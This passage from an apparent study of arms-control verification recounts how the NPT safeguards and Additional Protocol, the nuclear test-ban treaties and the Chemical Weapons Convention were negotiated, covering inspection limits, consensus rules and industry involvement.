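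They took five months to fill it, and the wording they chose was deliberately loose. In August a Soviet diplomat had admitted to a British colleague that Euratom helped keep the Germans from making nuclear weapons, and that its Belgian and Dutch inspectors would probably be reliable. A Soviet draft of 1 September did not name Euratom but let states make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". In October, Robert Schaetzel told Euratom's commission that its members could negotiate collectively under this wording (*Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel*, 1967). Britain's representative at NATO thought the ambiguity might help, because Moscow could tolerate interpretations that it could not accept as treaty text.

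According to the U.S. Department of State's history, the article that the co-chairs tabled on 18 January 1968 came from a proposal the United States had made the previous November. The American delegation added a public statement that the IAEA could make an agreement with another international organisation. American and Soviet negotiators had agreed in September that the article could establish only general principles, leaving the exact terms of inspection to later talks with the IAEA.

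### What the other states won

A dozen governments proposed changes to the August draft or sent comments. Mexico had the most success, as the co-chairs turned revised versions of its amendments into articles on peaceful nuclear technology, the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, disarmament and regional nuclear-free zones. Italy wanted a time limit on the treaty, and the new draft called for a conference after 25 years to decide by majority whether to extend it. Brazil and Romania objected that amendments to the treaty would bind states that had not ratified them, and the co-chairs dropped this rule. The safeguards article now protected the economic and technological development of the inspected states.

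The co-chairs conceded less on their own weapons. Mexico's disarmament article had listed specific goals, including an end to all nuclear tests and the elimination of existing stockpiles. West Germany complained in March 1968 that the revised article was still not concrete enough. India's demand that international controls apply to every party, including the nuclear powers, failed.

Brazilian and Nigerian delegates complained about the "run-around" they had received in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons were planning their own conference for March 1968, and the superpowers got it postponed until August only by supporting it. American officials thought this conference was one reason the Soviet Union settled the safeguards article in January. Pressure from these states may therefore have sped up the deal, but it did not give them a part in drafting it.

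The co-chairs also had a way around the committee's consensus rule. According to a note to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet co-chair, Alexei Roshchin, said in late summer 1967 that the committee could not endorse the treaty without unanimity. But he saw no difficulty in reporting to the General Assembly that the co-chairs had submitted a treaty and that the committee had debated it.

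### Eighty-two meetings in Vienna

Most of the states that ratified early had until the end of February 1972 to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. In April 1970 the agency's Board set up a committee, open to all members, to advise on what these agreements should contain. Nearly 50 states took part. The committee met 82 times between June 1970 and 10 March 1971 and resolved every difficult point without a vote, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for negotiation* (1971).

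In *Safeguards*, a set of short essays by five delegates, the West German representative, Ungerer (1971), described four camps. States with little nuclear activity that had already ratified wanted a quick result, and some of their allies would have kept the existing IAEA rules. States with large nuclear industries had signed but were waiting to see the safeguards before ratifying. Those outside Euratom wanted the same treatment as its members. The last group, states that had not signed and some developing countries, mainly wanted to avoid paying for inspections.

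The industrial states had the most leverage. Ungerer wrote that failure in Vienna would have impeded or even prevented ratification in several countries. West Germany and Japan had depended on allies and letters in Geneva, but in Vienna they could argue their case directly. West Germany wanted guarantees against "undue interference" in its nuclear industry. Ryukichi Imai attended many of the meetings while working for the Japan Atomic Power Company, which ran nuclear plants. He wanted inspectors to rely on national accounts and statistics and to leave companies' proprietary information alone, and he thought human inspectors might not be the most reliable source of evidence.

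Delegates did much of the bargaining outside the meeting room. Peter Kelly of the British delegation recalled opponents settling disputes in the lounge and nearby restaurants, and he once finished a counter-draft at 6.35 in the morning. This informality probably helped them reach agreement in nine months, but it does not explain why the compromises favoured the industrial states, which could still refuse to ratify.

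### What inspectors could see

The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. It is the model for what are now called comprehensive safeguards agreements. An IAEA paper later explained that these agreements covered a country's whole nuclear fuel cycle, while earlier ones covered particular plants or materials. In exchange for this broader coverage, the committee limited how closely inspectors could look.

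The system starts with accounting. The government keeps a national account of its nuclear material, based on plant operators' records, and the agency checks it with independent measurements. For accounting purposes, the plant consists of one or more "material balance areas". In each, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

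Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 410 kg, so if it measures 407 kg, it is 3 kg short. Small gains and losses are normal in industrial processing, so the agency must also say how precise its figure for the shortfall is. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one weapon, although Baker reports that critics think this estimate is much too high. Accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so the system doesn't cover mines.

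On routine visits, inspectors can normally go only to "strategic points", where they can best measure or observe the material. Delegates gave different accounts of how these points would be chosen. Ungerer wrote that the state and the agency would define them jointly, while the American delegate, Myron Kratzer, wrote that the agency would select them in advance. Imai admitted that delegates did not always share the same understanding of what they had agreed. Much of the detail went into "subsidiary arrangements", which the agency would work out with each country.

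A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive process. Inspectors then measure what enters and leaves without watching the process, an early form of managed access.

The committee also capped the amount of routine inspection. A research reactor might get one inspection a year, while a large plant for reprocessing used fuel could have inspectors present continuously. Within these limits, the amount of inspection depends partly on how well the state keeps its own accounts. Imai regretted that the committee did not have more time to discuss the limits.

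To protect commercial secrets, the agency may ask only for the information it needs and must keep it confidential. Under the IAEA model text, it can publish summaries about a country's nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Japan pressed for especially strict rules on disclosure. According to an IAEA report that Baker cites, the agency had no substantiated leak after 1970, but this is the agency's own account. A government can also refuse any particular inspector, though repeated refusals may lead to action by the Board.

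When routine inspections do not give the agency enough information, it can ask for a special inspection with wider access. It must first consult the state, which has to agree to the additional access. If the state refuses, the Board can conclude that it cannot verify compliance and report the matter to the Security Council. In practice, inspectors mostly saw declared material, so they had little chance of finding the evidence to justify asking for a special inspection. Baker writes that investigations of suspected secret sites became much more frequent only under a later type of agreement.

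### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that it had come close to making nuclear weapons in facilities it had never declared.

The accounting had worked better at the plants it covered. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a bomb's worth of material from a plant under one of these agreements. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria pursued weapons through secret facilities, and the agreements did not give the agency enough power to detect them. Accounts can sometimes point to hidden activity. In North Korea, the first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it claimed. But accounts help less when both the plant and its material are secret.

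Experts have suggested that the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret facilities, and thought few states could build a self-contained fuel cycle. Baker warns that these experts usually give little evidence. One participant, Imai, did write in an essay that safeguards were meant to deter diversion by making it detectable, and he distinguished this from "internationally-sponsored spy activities".

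Fixing the gap took six years. A committee of IAEA members negotiated a new model agreement in 1996 and 1997. The second volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) covers this period. Many of the old objections returned. Early drafts by the agency's staff would have let inspectors take environmental samples almost anywhere in a country to look for traces of nuclear material. Governments worried about intrusion and what their constitutions allowed, and developing countries feared that the cost would reduce technical assistance. The nuclear powers again offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants to reassure competitors.

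The result was the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which supplements a state's existing agreement.

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and most facilities that hold it | Also mines, related equipment factories, some research and other buildings at nuclear sites |
| Access beyond routine inspections | Special inspections with the state's agreement | Visits to the additional declared places, usually at 24 hours' notice |
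| Suspected secret sites | Very limited means of investigating | Environmental sampling at any location, with some exceptions |

The last power is limited, because a state may say that it cannot provide access to a place it has not declared. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a nearby location or by other means.

An Additional Protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and an individual state, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), and no state has to conclude one. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace. South Africa has a protocol and supports universal adoption, but still regards it as voluntary. A draft final document from an NPT review conference likewise called joining "the sovereign decision of any State".

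At the end of 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. The number with both is growing slowly. It was 134 at the end of 2022, not counting Iran, and Nuclear Engineering International gives 136 for 2023. Bringing a protocol into force can take many years. The Board approved Algeria's in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) still lists no date of entry into force.

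Even with the protocol, the agency often cannot quickly rule out secret activity. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) reports that, for 2022, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 74 of the 134 states with the protocol, and was still evaluating the other 60. For states with only the comprehensive agreement, the agency does not claim to have ruled out secret facilities.

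The reform gave inspectors more access but did not change the response to violations. Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that enforcement often depends on what the great powers want.

### The price of wide membership

Defenders of the 1971 rules can reply that fewer states would have joined the treaty if inspections had been more intrusive. Ungerer's account supports them, since states with major nuclear industries had made ratification conditional on safeguards they could accept. As a West German negotiator, he had reason to stress that threat, but American records from 1967 show that the same objections were also raised in private.

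By 5 March 1971, though, five days before the committee finished, 63 states without nuclear weapons had already ratified the treaty. The concessions were needed mainly for a smaller number of industrial countries, which mattered more because they had the plants and expertise to make weapons. American officials believed that Moscow had first valued the treaty largely as an extra control on West Germany. An agreement that inspected countries without reactors and left out West Germany would have been worth much less to either superpower.

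It is less clear that the concessions to industry caused the failure in Iraq. Strategic points, inspection limits and confidentiality rules protected companies at declared plants, while Iraq exploited the IAEA's weak powers to look anywhere else. The agency's older rules, which some delegations wanted to keep, covered even less, so they would not have solved this problem. A stronger right to search would also have applied in West Germany and Japan, and their companies might well have resisted it. But none of the four camps that Ungerer describes asked for a system to find secret facilities.

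Many states later adopted the protocol, which suggests that they can accept more intrusive inspections than the 1971 model allowed, but does not prove that they would have accepted them in 1971. By 1997, governments had seen a serious failure in Iraq and had more than two decades of experience with inspectors. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, which gives some support for accepting a limited system first.

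The procedure had a clearer effect on how easily states could correct the original rules. In January 1968 the American delegation told the Geneva committee that the IAEA could change its safeguards without a treaty amendment, which would have needed the approval of every nuclear power in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board. But the safeguards took the form of separate agreements, so the agency needed each state's consent to gain the new powers. Most states with significant nuclear activity have consented, though a government that wants to hide a weapons programme can still refuse.

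## Nuclear test bans: scientists, three powers and the consensus rule

The NPT's inspection rules came after the treaty itself, but in the case of nuclear testing, scientists from both sides of the Cold War designed a monitoring network in 1958, before their governments had agreed to ban anything. Three powers concluded a first treaty in Moscow in 1963, after ten days of talks. It had no inspectors or organisation. A much larger group of states negotiated a second treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. It has an elaborate monitoring network, but thirty years later it is still not in force.

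A test ban makes it harder to develop new weapons, because few governments would rely on an untested advanced bomb design. Such a ban is fairly easy to check above ground, where an explosion scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect. But an explosion deep underground may produce only a tremor that looks much like a small earthquake.

### The Conference of Experts

The scientists met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Secretary of State Dulles told the American experts to treat their task as purely technical and said he did not expect them to need political guidance. But according to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Washington had not decided how small an explosion a control system must be able to detect, so the scientists had to choose for themselves. The State Department sent fairly junior advisers, while the Soviet delegation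 included a senior diplomat as a full member.

The experts studied four kinds of evidence: sound waves, radio signals, radioactive debris and seismic waves. The size of the network depended on the need to distinguish explosions from earthquakes using seismic waves. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake usually pushes it outward in some directions and pulls it inward in others. Seismologists could therefore tell the two apart by the first movement on their instruments, but the Western scientists wanted a clear reading from five stations. Identifying smaller explosions required stations closer together.

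The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts worldwide. By Western estimates, these would identify only 5% of underground explosions of one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and half of five-kiloton explosions. Two Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. William Penney of the British delegation then proposed a compromise of about 170 land posts and several ships, which would work well for explosions of five kilotons or more. James Fisk, who led the Western side, tried to find out whether Washington considered this an acceptable risk. He got no answer, but the experts still recommended a system much like Penney's.

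They also agreed that inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. They expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that the network could not distinguish from explosions of about five kilotons. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account that the CIA later declassified, counted the agreement on inspections among three major Soviet political concessions. The other two were allowing foreign observers on flights to collect air samples and accepting 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory, each with a staff of at least 30. He concluded that the Soviet Union did not plan to cheat, partly because its delegates had pressed for a more sensitive system than the West wanted.

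The Soviet delegation also raised the question of who would staff the posts, but the Western scientists refused to discuss it because they considered it political. On 22 August, the day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on its report and to suspend American tests for a year once the talks began.

### New data after the report

The experts based their conclusions about underground explosions on a single nuclear test, Rainier, which the United States had conducted in Nevada in September 1957. Investigators knew exactly where the test had taken place but still needed more than two months to find radioactive material.

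In October 1958, the United States carried out more underground tests in the Hardtack II series. The seismic signals were only about 60% as strong as expected, and the first movement was harder to read at long distances. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, government seismologists concluded from this that the experts' statements about five-kiloton explosions applied "more nearly to about 20 KT".

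Senior American officials discussed the results at the end of December. They could ask for more inspections, improve the network, or leave small underground explosions out of the ban. Any of these would reopen a report that the Soviet delegation regarded as final. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, expected the Soviets to suspect American motives at first but thought they would probably accept the data if he approached them properly.

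The experts had also underestimated how easily a country could hide a test. At the conference, the physicist Hans Bethe presented a paper meant to prove that muffling an underground explosion could not significantly weaken its seismic waves. By 1963, American estimates were that muffling could weaken the waves by a factor of 200 or more.

The scientists had done what their governments asked, but on very little evidence. Their report was harder to correct than a scientific paper because it had become a bargaining position, and its figure of 170 to 180 posts remained the basis for negotiation for three years. Better data might not have saved the talks, because in August 1958 the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission both believed that a test ban on its own would endanger American security. The papers for the December meeting already contained a fallback proposal to end atmospheric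 tests at once and study underground ones later. The 1963 treaty was close to that proposal.

### A control body that nobody built

Only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took part in the diplomatic talks that followed. All three stopped testing while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists doubts about verification and domestic demands for new tests among the pressures on this moratorium. It lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began its largest series of tests up to that point. By then the delegates had met 338 times.

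The three powers disagreed about who would run the control system as well as how many posts it needed. In March 1961, the Soviet Union demanded that a collective body replace the single administrator, with equal representation and rights for the Western states, the Soviet bloc and the nonaligned states.

A Western draft treaty of 27 August 1962 proposed an International Scientific Commission of 15 states. In practice, four would come from the West, four from the East and seven from the nonaligned countries. Despite the commission's name, governments could send anyone they liked, scientist or not. Most decisions would need only a majority, but each of the three nuclear powers could veto the annual budget and the choice of executive officer, who would run the staff.

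The executive officer would certify which unexplained tremors qualified for inspection. The United States or Britain would then choose which of those on Soviet territory to inspect, and the Soviet Union would choose among those on American or British territory, with the same annual quota for each side. The draft left the quota blank.

### What Khrushchev thought he had been offered

The two sides' positions on the quota moved several times.

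| Date | Annual inspections the Western powers wanted in the Soviet Union | Annual inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Early November 1962 | 8 to 10 | No compulsory inspections |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| June 1963 | 7 | None |

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as a cover for espionage. Time's *Russia* quoted him as saying, "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom." He nevertheless wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, offering two or three inspections a year. He said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October that two to four would be enough.

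Dean denied this. He said that he had told Kuznetsov, then and again on 7 November, that two or three would not be enough, and that the figure he had mentioned was eight to ten. Kennedy repeated this account in his reply on 28 December.

In late October, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also had a less official conversation with Yevgeny Fedorov, who had led the Soviet scientists in 1958. They knew each other from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed arms control. The Soviets said Wiesner had told Fedorov that two or three inspections would open the way to an agreement. According to Jacobson and Stein, Wiesner had said only that the United States could probably lower its demand if the Soviet Union again accepted a small number of inspections. He meant to restart the talks, not to suggest that three or four inspections would be enough.

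Khrushchev later said that he had persuaded the Council of Ministers to make the offer on the understanding that the United States would accept it. When the United States asked for more, he felt betrayed. He said he could not ask his colleagues for another concession because his opponents at home and in China would argue that the West would raise its demands again. This account suited him, but some American officials conceded that the Soviet side might have "honestly misunderstood" the conversations.

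The dispute also hurt the United States in the Eighteen Nation Committee, the Geneva forum that later debated the NPT. American delegates rejected the Soviet account of Dean's meetings but never denied that of Wiesner's. This damaged their case with the eight nonaligned members, because Wiesner had explained the science of detection to those members.

Private talks in Washington and New York in January 1963 failed after about two weeks. The Americans wanted to settle how inspections would work before agreeing on how many to allow. They proposed rules for choosing which suspicious events to inspect, setting the size of the search area and protecting secret military sites. The Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the number first and refused to discuss the rest. In February, the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was reportedly willing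 to accept six, and Wiesner thought five would give adequate security.

The Soviet refusal to discuss how inspections would work suggests a disagreement wider than the gap between three and seven inspections, though that gap looks small enough for a misunderstanding to have decided the outcome. In July 1962, months before the disputed conversations, the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, doubted that Khrushchev would accept more than one or two inspections a year and thought he would probably accept none. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his explanation that Khrushchev was "obsessed" with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, which is the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe.

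The United States may not have been able to ratify a compromise either. In May 1963, Senator Joseph Clark estimated that at most 57 senators would support the proposal for seven inspections, ten short of the necessary two-thirds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called that proposal inconsistent with national security. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have approved a complete ban with any number of inspections. The misunderstanding made the talks more bitter, but both governments had stronger reasons for failing to agree.

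### Ten days in Moscow

In June 1963, the three governments announced high-level talks in Moscow. The Americans prepared mainly for a complete ban, but on 2 July Khrushchev publicly ruled out inspections. The talks opened on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled a treaty on 25 July. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and it allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the country's borders.

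The negotiators removed the need for inspectors by leaving out most underground tests. In Coe and Vaynman's terms this was a closed deal, which each side could check with its own instruments. Senator Thomas Dodd had made the same point in a May resolution sponsored by 34 senators. He had strongly criticised the proposals for a complete ban but supported a ban on tests in the atmosphere and oceans, because the United States could already monitor such tests without entering Soviet territory. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

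The United States and Britain had proposed this solution before the Moscow talks, submitting a draft partial ban in August 1962 on the same day as a draft complete ban. All eight nonaligned members of the Geneva committee had supported the idea by then, but the Soviet Union still rejected it.

Kennedy kept the Moscow talks unusually secret. Only six officials outside the White House could read the delegation's cables, and he cleared every message to the delegation himself. The six did not include the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, although he had recently become a full member of the committee that advised the president on the test ban. The Joint Chiefs had dissented from the plan to keep pursuing a complete ban. Secrecy gave opponents less opportunity to organise against particular concessions, as Stasavage's model would predict. But Kennedy still needed the Senate's approval, and choosing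 a ban that required no inspections probably helped him more there than secrecy did.

The three governments reached agreement in July 1963 because the scope of the ban had changed and the Soviet Union was now willing to accept it. Having few participants was not enough, since the same three governments had already negotiated for years without success.

Limiting the talks to three powers also had a drawback, because it left out France and China, and neither signed the treaty. France had told Khrushchev in 1958 that it would accept a test ban only alongside other disarmament, and it was building its own arsenal. China had lost Soviet help with its nuclear programme and wanted a bomb too. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three powers kept testing underground, and no international body existed to judge whether anyone had broken the treaty.

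### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden had suggested another way of preparing for a complete ban. In August 1962, its delegate Alva Myrdal told the Geneva committee that about 800 seismic stations were already operating around the world. After a French underground test that May, some 65 countries had reported it to an American government survey within six weeks. She proposed building on these stations instead of creating a new network, partly because she thought scientists would be keener to take part if they could continue their normal research. Sweden also wanted an international scientific commission to start work before there was a treaty.

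In 1976, acting on a Swedish proposal, the Geneva disarmament committee set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Government-appointed seismologists from East, West and nonaligned countries met to work out how states could exchange seismic data. They did not have to decide whether to ban testing or what would count as a violation.

The group first tested its ideas worldwide in 1984, when stations sent basic measurements of each tremor over the weather services' telecommunications network. A second trial, in 1991, added full recordings of the seismic waves. The third began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty, and ran continuously with an experimental data centre near Washington. This trial became the prototype for the treaty's monitoring system.

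The experts of 1958 had seven weeks and data from one relevant explosion, while the later group had almost twenty years and could change its design after each trial. The later group also kept working through long periods when a complete ban was not politically possible, so a tested system was available when that changed. The group did not cause the change. The Cold War had ended, and by early 1996 all five recognised nuclear powers were ready, or nearly ready, to stop testing.

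### India's veto

Formal negotiations began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Eighteen Nation Committee. The Conference works by consensus, like the talks on autonomous weapons. By early 1996, delegates had a draft with hundreds of disputed passages in brackets. At the end of May, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the negotiations, replaced it with a chair's text, which he revised in June.

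His text let delegations judge the treaty as a whole instead of defending each piece of bracketed wording. It also made him responsible for choosing between positions that governments had not reconciled, including their positions on when the treaty would enter into force.

Britain, China and Russia insisted that the treaty should not bind them until India, Pakistan and Israel had joined. These three had nuclear weapons or the ability to make them, and none belonged to the NPT. The United States would have accepted an easier condition. Ramaker's revised text used a general criterion to avoid singling out the three. Annex 2 of the treaty lists 44 states that took part in the conference's 1996 session and had nuclear power or research reactors, according to IAEA records. Under Article XIV, all 44 must ratify before the treaty enters into force.

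India had called for an end to nuclear testing since 1954, but it now opposed the treaty. It objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to a timetable for giving up their weapons. It also saw the clause as an attempt to force it to join. In August 1996, India blocked the conference from adopting the text or sending it to the General Assembly.

To get around the veto, Australia submitted the same text to the General Assembly, which could decide by majority. On 10 September, the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. Bennett reports that governments increasingly use the Assembly to bypass the deadlocked conference.

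The change of forum removed India's veto over the text but not its veto over entry into force, which Article XIV also gave to 43 other states. Supporters could not easily remove this clause in New York, because Britain, China and Russia had accepted the text on the understanding that the clause would stay. If the treaty has not entered into force three years after opening for signature, the states that have ratified it can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement that all 44 states ratify.

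### Monitoring without inspections

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. In November, the signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, like the one already preparing for the chemical weapons treaty. The planned monitoring network has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations use seismic instruments, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-frequency sound and equipment that samples the air for radioactive material.

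Most of this network now operates and sends data to the signatories. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, although it was only partly complete at the time of the first. Baker found no known major failure in its record, though few countries have tested it since 1996. States draw their own conclusions from the data, because the organisation's staff do not formally decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion.

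The commission cannot order an on-site inspection before the treaty enters into force. It has practised inspections in large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, but only with the host's agreement. After entry into force, any party could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A 51-member Executive Council would have to decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour.

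The 30-vote threshold was a compromise. The United States had wanted inspections to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, while China wanted the council to approve each one. The rule makes it harder for one state to harass another, but a government that suspects cheating must persuade most of the council. Under the Western draft of 1962, once the executive officer had certified an event, the nuclear powers could have chosen what to inspect in each other's territory, within the quota.

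On 13 October 1999, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which needed 67 votes in favour and received 48, with 51 against. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test to keep its arsenal reliable. The possibility of hidden tests had also been the main difficulty in 1958. Because the treaty was not in force, its supporters could cite the monitoring network but not a working right of inspection.

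In 2026, the treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

The drafters could have required a fixed number of ratifications instead, as many treaties do. More than 170 states have ratified, so the organisation would have received its full powers long ago, including the right to inspect its parties. The clause they chose has blocked those inspections for three decades. But with a fixed number, the United States, China and India might still have stayed out, and inspections would matter most in those countries. Britain, China and Russia might also have refused to sign a treaty that bound them and left India free to test.

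## Chemical weapons: industry at the table and inspections on demand

In 1992, the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a treaty against chemical weapons under the same consensus rule that allowed India to stop it from adopting the test ban four years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans these weapons completely and requires countries that have them to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, began work in The Hague in 1997.

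Some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas also go into pesticides, inks and plastics, so the OPCW has to inspect private factories as well as military sites. Chemical companies helped the negotiators work out how to do this, and inspectors now visit their plants routinely. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory. Governments weakened this power to protect their own secrets, and none is publicly known to have used it.

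### From a disputed draft to a chair's text

In the 1970s, Western governments demanded on-site inspections and the Soviet bloc rejected any. The United States and the Soviet Union still held private talks on chemical weapons from 1974 to 1980. In *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000), Kenyon traces several provisions of the final treaty to those talks, including the declarations, the ten-year period for destroying weapons and a voluntary form of inspection on request. Kenyon was a British diplomat who later ran the staff of the treaty's preparatory commission.

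In 1984, the Geneva conference gave a committee a mandate to negotiate a full treaty. That March, a United Nations report had confirmed the use of mustard gas and nerve agent in the war between Iraq and Iran. Delegates worked from a "rolling text", which they updated as they negotiated. It set out the agreed wording and used brackets and footnotes for what was not yet agreed, and some of the brackets stayed for years.

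The two countries with the largest stockpiles, meanwhile, dealt with them in private. By the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and the United States about 29,000. In September 1989, their foreign ministers signed a memorandum in Wyoming on data exchanges and trial inspections. Soviet officials had to declassify the data before handing it over. Russian officials later reclassified it and then had to declassify it again. In June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and cut the arsenals by 80%, with each side's inspectors watching the other destroy its weapons, according to *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons*.

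These agreements showed the other delegations that both countries were serious, but the two powers could not impose their terms on the rest. The United States wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined the treaty. Many governments thought this resembled the privilege that the NPT had given the nuclear powers. In May 1991, shortly after the Gulf War, Bush gave up the reserve and promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation.

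In January 1992, the Conference on Disarmament told the committee to finish that year and appointed a German ambassador, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, as its chairman. Australia submitted a complete draft of its own in March to speed things up. In June, von Wagner replaced the rolling text with a chair's text, which he defended in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992). He wrote that on most subjects he had only recorded what delegates had already agreed or nearly agreed. The main exceptions were:

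- the inspection of ordinary chemical plants;
- some details of challenge inspections;
- export controls between members;
- the classification of certain chemicals.

He wrote these parts himself and left some of the details for members to settle once they had practical experience.

Russia received special treatment after its foreign minister warned in February 1992 that it might not be able to destroy its weapons within ten years. Von Wagner kept the deadline but lowered the early targets and allowed the full membership to grant an extension. Russia finished in 2017, ten years after the original deadline, and the United States finished in 2023, sixteen years after it.

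The delegations accepted the final draft on 7 August 1992 (Los Angeles Times, *After Decades, Accord Reached on Chemical Arms Draft Treaty*, 1992). A chair's text does not guarantee agreement, as Jaap Ramaker later found with the test ban. The chemical treaty had the advantage of imposing the same ban on everyone. It also required 65 ratifications to enter into force but did not specify which states had to ratify, so no single country could delay it.

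### How the companies came in

Companies had no vote in Geneva, but governments needed their knowledge because diplomats could not easily judge what an inspector would learn from a reactor vessel or a set of production records. The chemical industry became involved from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the treaty. National trade associations advised their governments and sent experts to meet the delegates. In *Still Rudderless* (1999), the American arms control researcher Amy Smithson credits the US Chemical Manufacturers Association with a constructive part in designing the inspections, though she is otherwise very critical of how Washington carried out the treaty.

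Governments also tested draft procedures at working plants. Australia reported on a trial inspection in its chemical industry in June 1986, and other countries held their own. These trials let companies see what inspectors would ask for before the rules were final. In January 1991, Canada and the Netherlands reported to the Conference on Disarmament on a joint trial of a challenge inspection.

In September 1989, the Australian government invited other governments and chemical companies to a conference in Canberra, and 65 governments attended. Representatives of companies that made 95% of the world's chemicals publicly pledged to support a treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Australia's chief industry delegate called it "the first time the global chemistry industry has ever made a statement on anything". Before that, the major producers had disagreed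 about whether to accept inspections.

Chemical companies had reasons to cooperate. Investigators had linked European companies to Libya's attempts to make chemical weapons, which embarrassed the whole industry. Western governments had already begun to restrict exports of the ingredients, and a treaty offered one set of rules that competitors would also have to follow. The convention later added another incentive by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American companies would have lost customers if the United States had not joined.

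The Canberra conference's effect on the result is harder to judge. The Wyoming memorandum followed within days, and the two superpowers had been moving towards a ban for other reasons. The companies' support probably mattered more in Washington. Smithson calls the American industry a "stalwart supporter" of ratification that told senators the paperwork and inspections were reasonable. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, only seven more than it needed.

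### What the companies obtained

Companies wanted inspections to concentrate on the plants most useful to a weapons programme. The treaty does this by sorting chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents, such as sarin, and a few of their immediate ingredients. A country may hold no more than a tonne of these chemicals in total, for purposes such as medicine and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities.

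Delegates disagreed most about plants that make none of these chemicals but could switch to them. Some wanted inspectors to study a few plants closely, others wanted light checks on many plants, and a third group wanted nothing beyond Schedule 3. Von Wagner included the other plants but delayed their inspection until the fourth year after entry into force. These are the limits in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* for commercial plants:

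| Chemicals at the plant | Country must declare the plant above | Routine inspection possible above | Minimum notice | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
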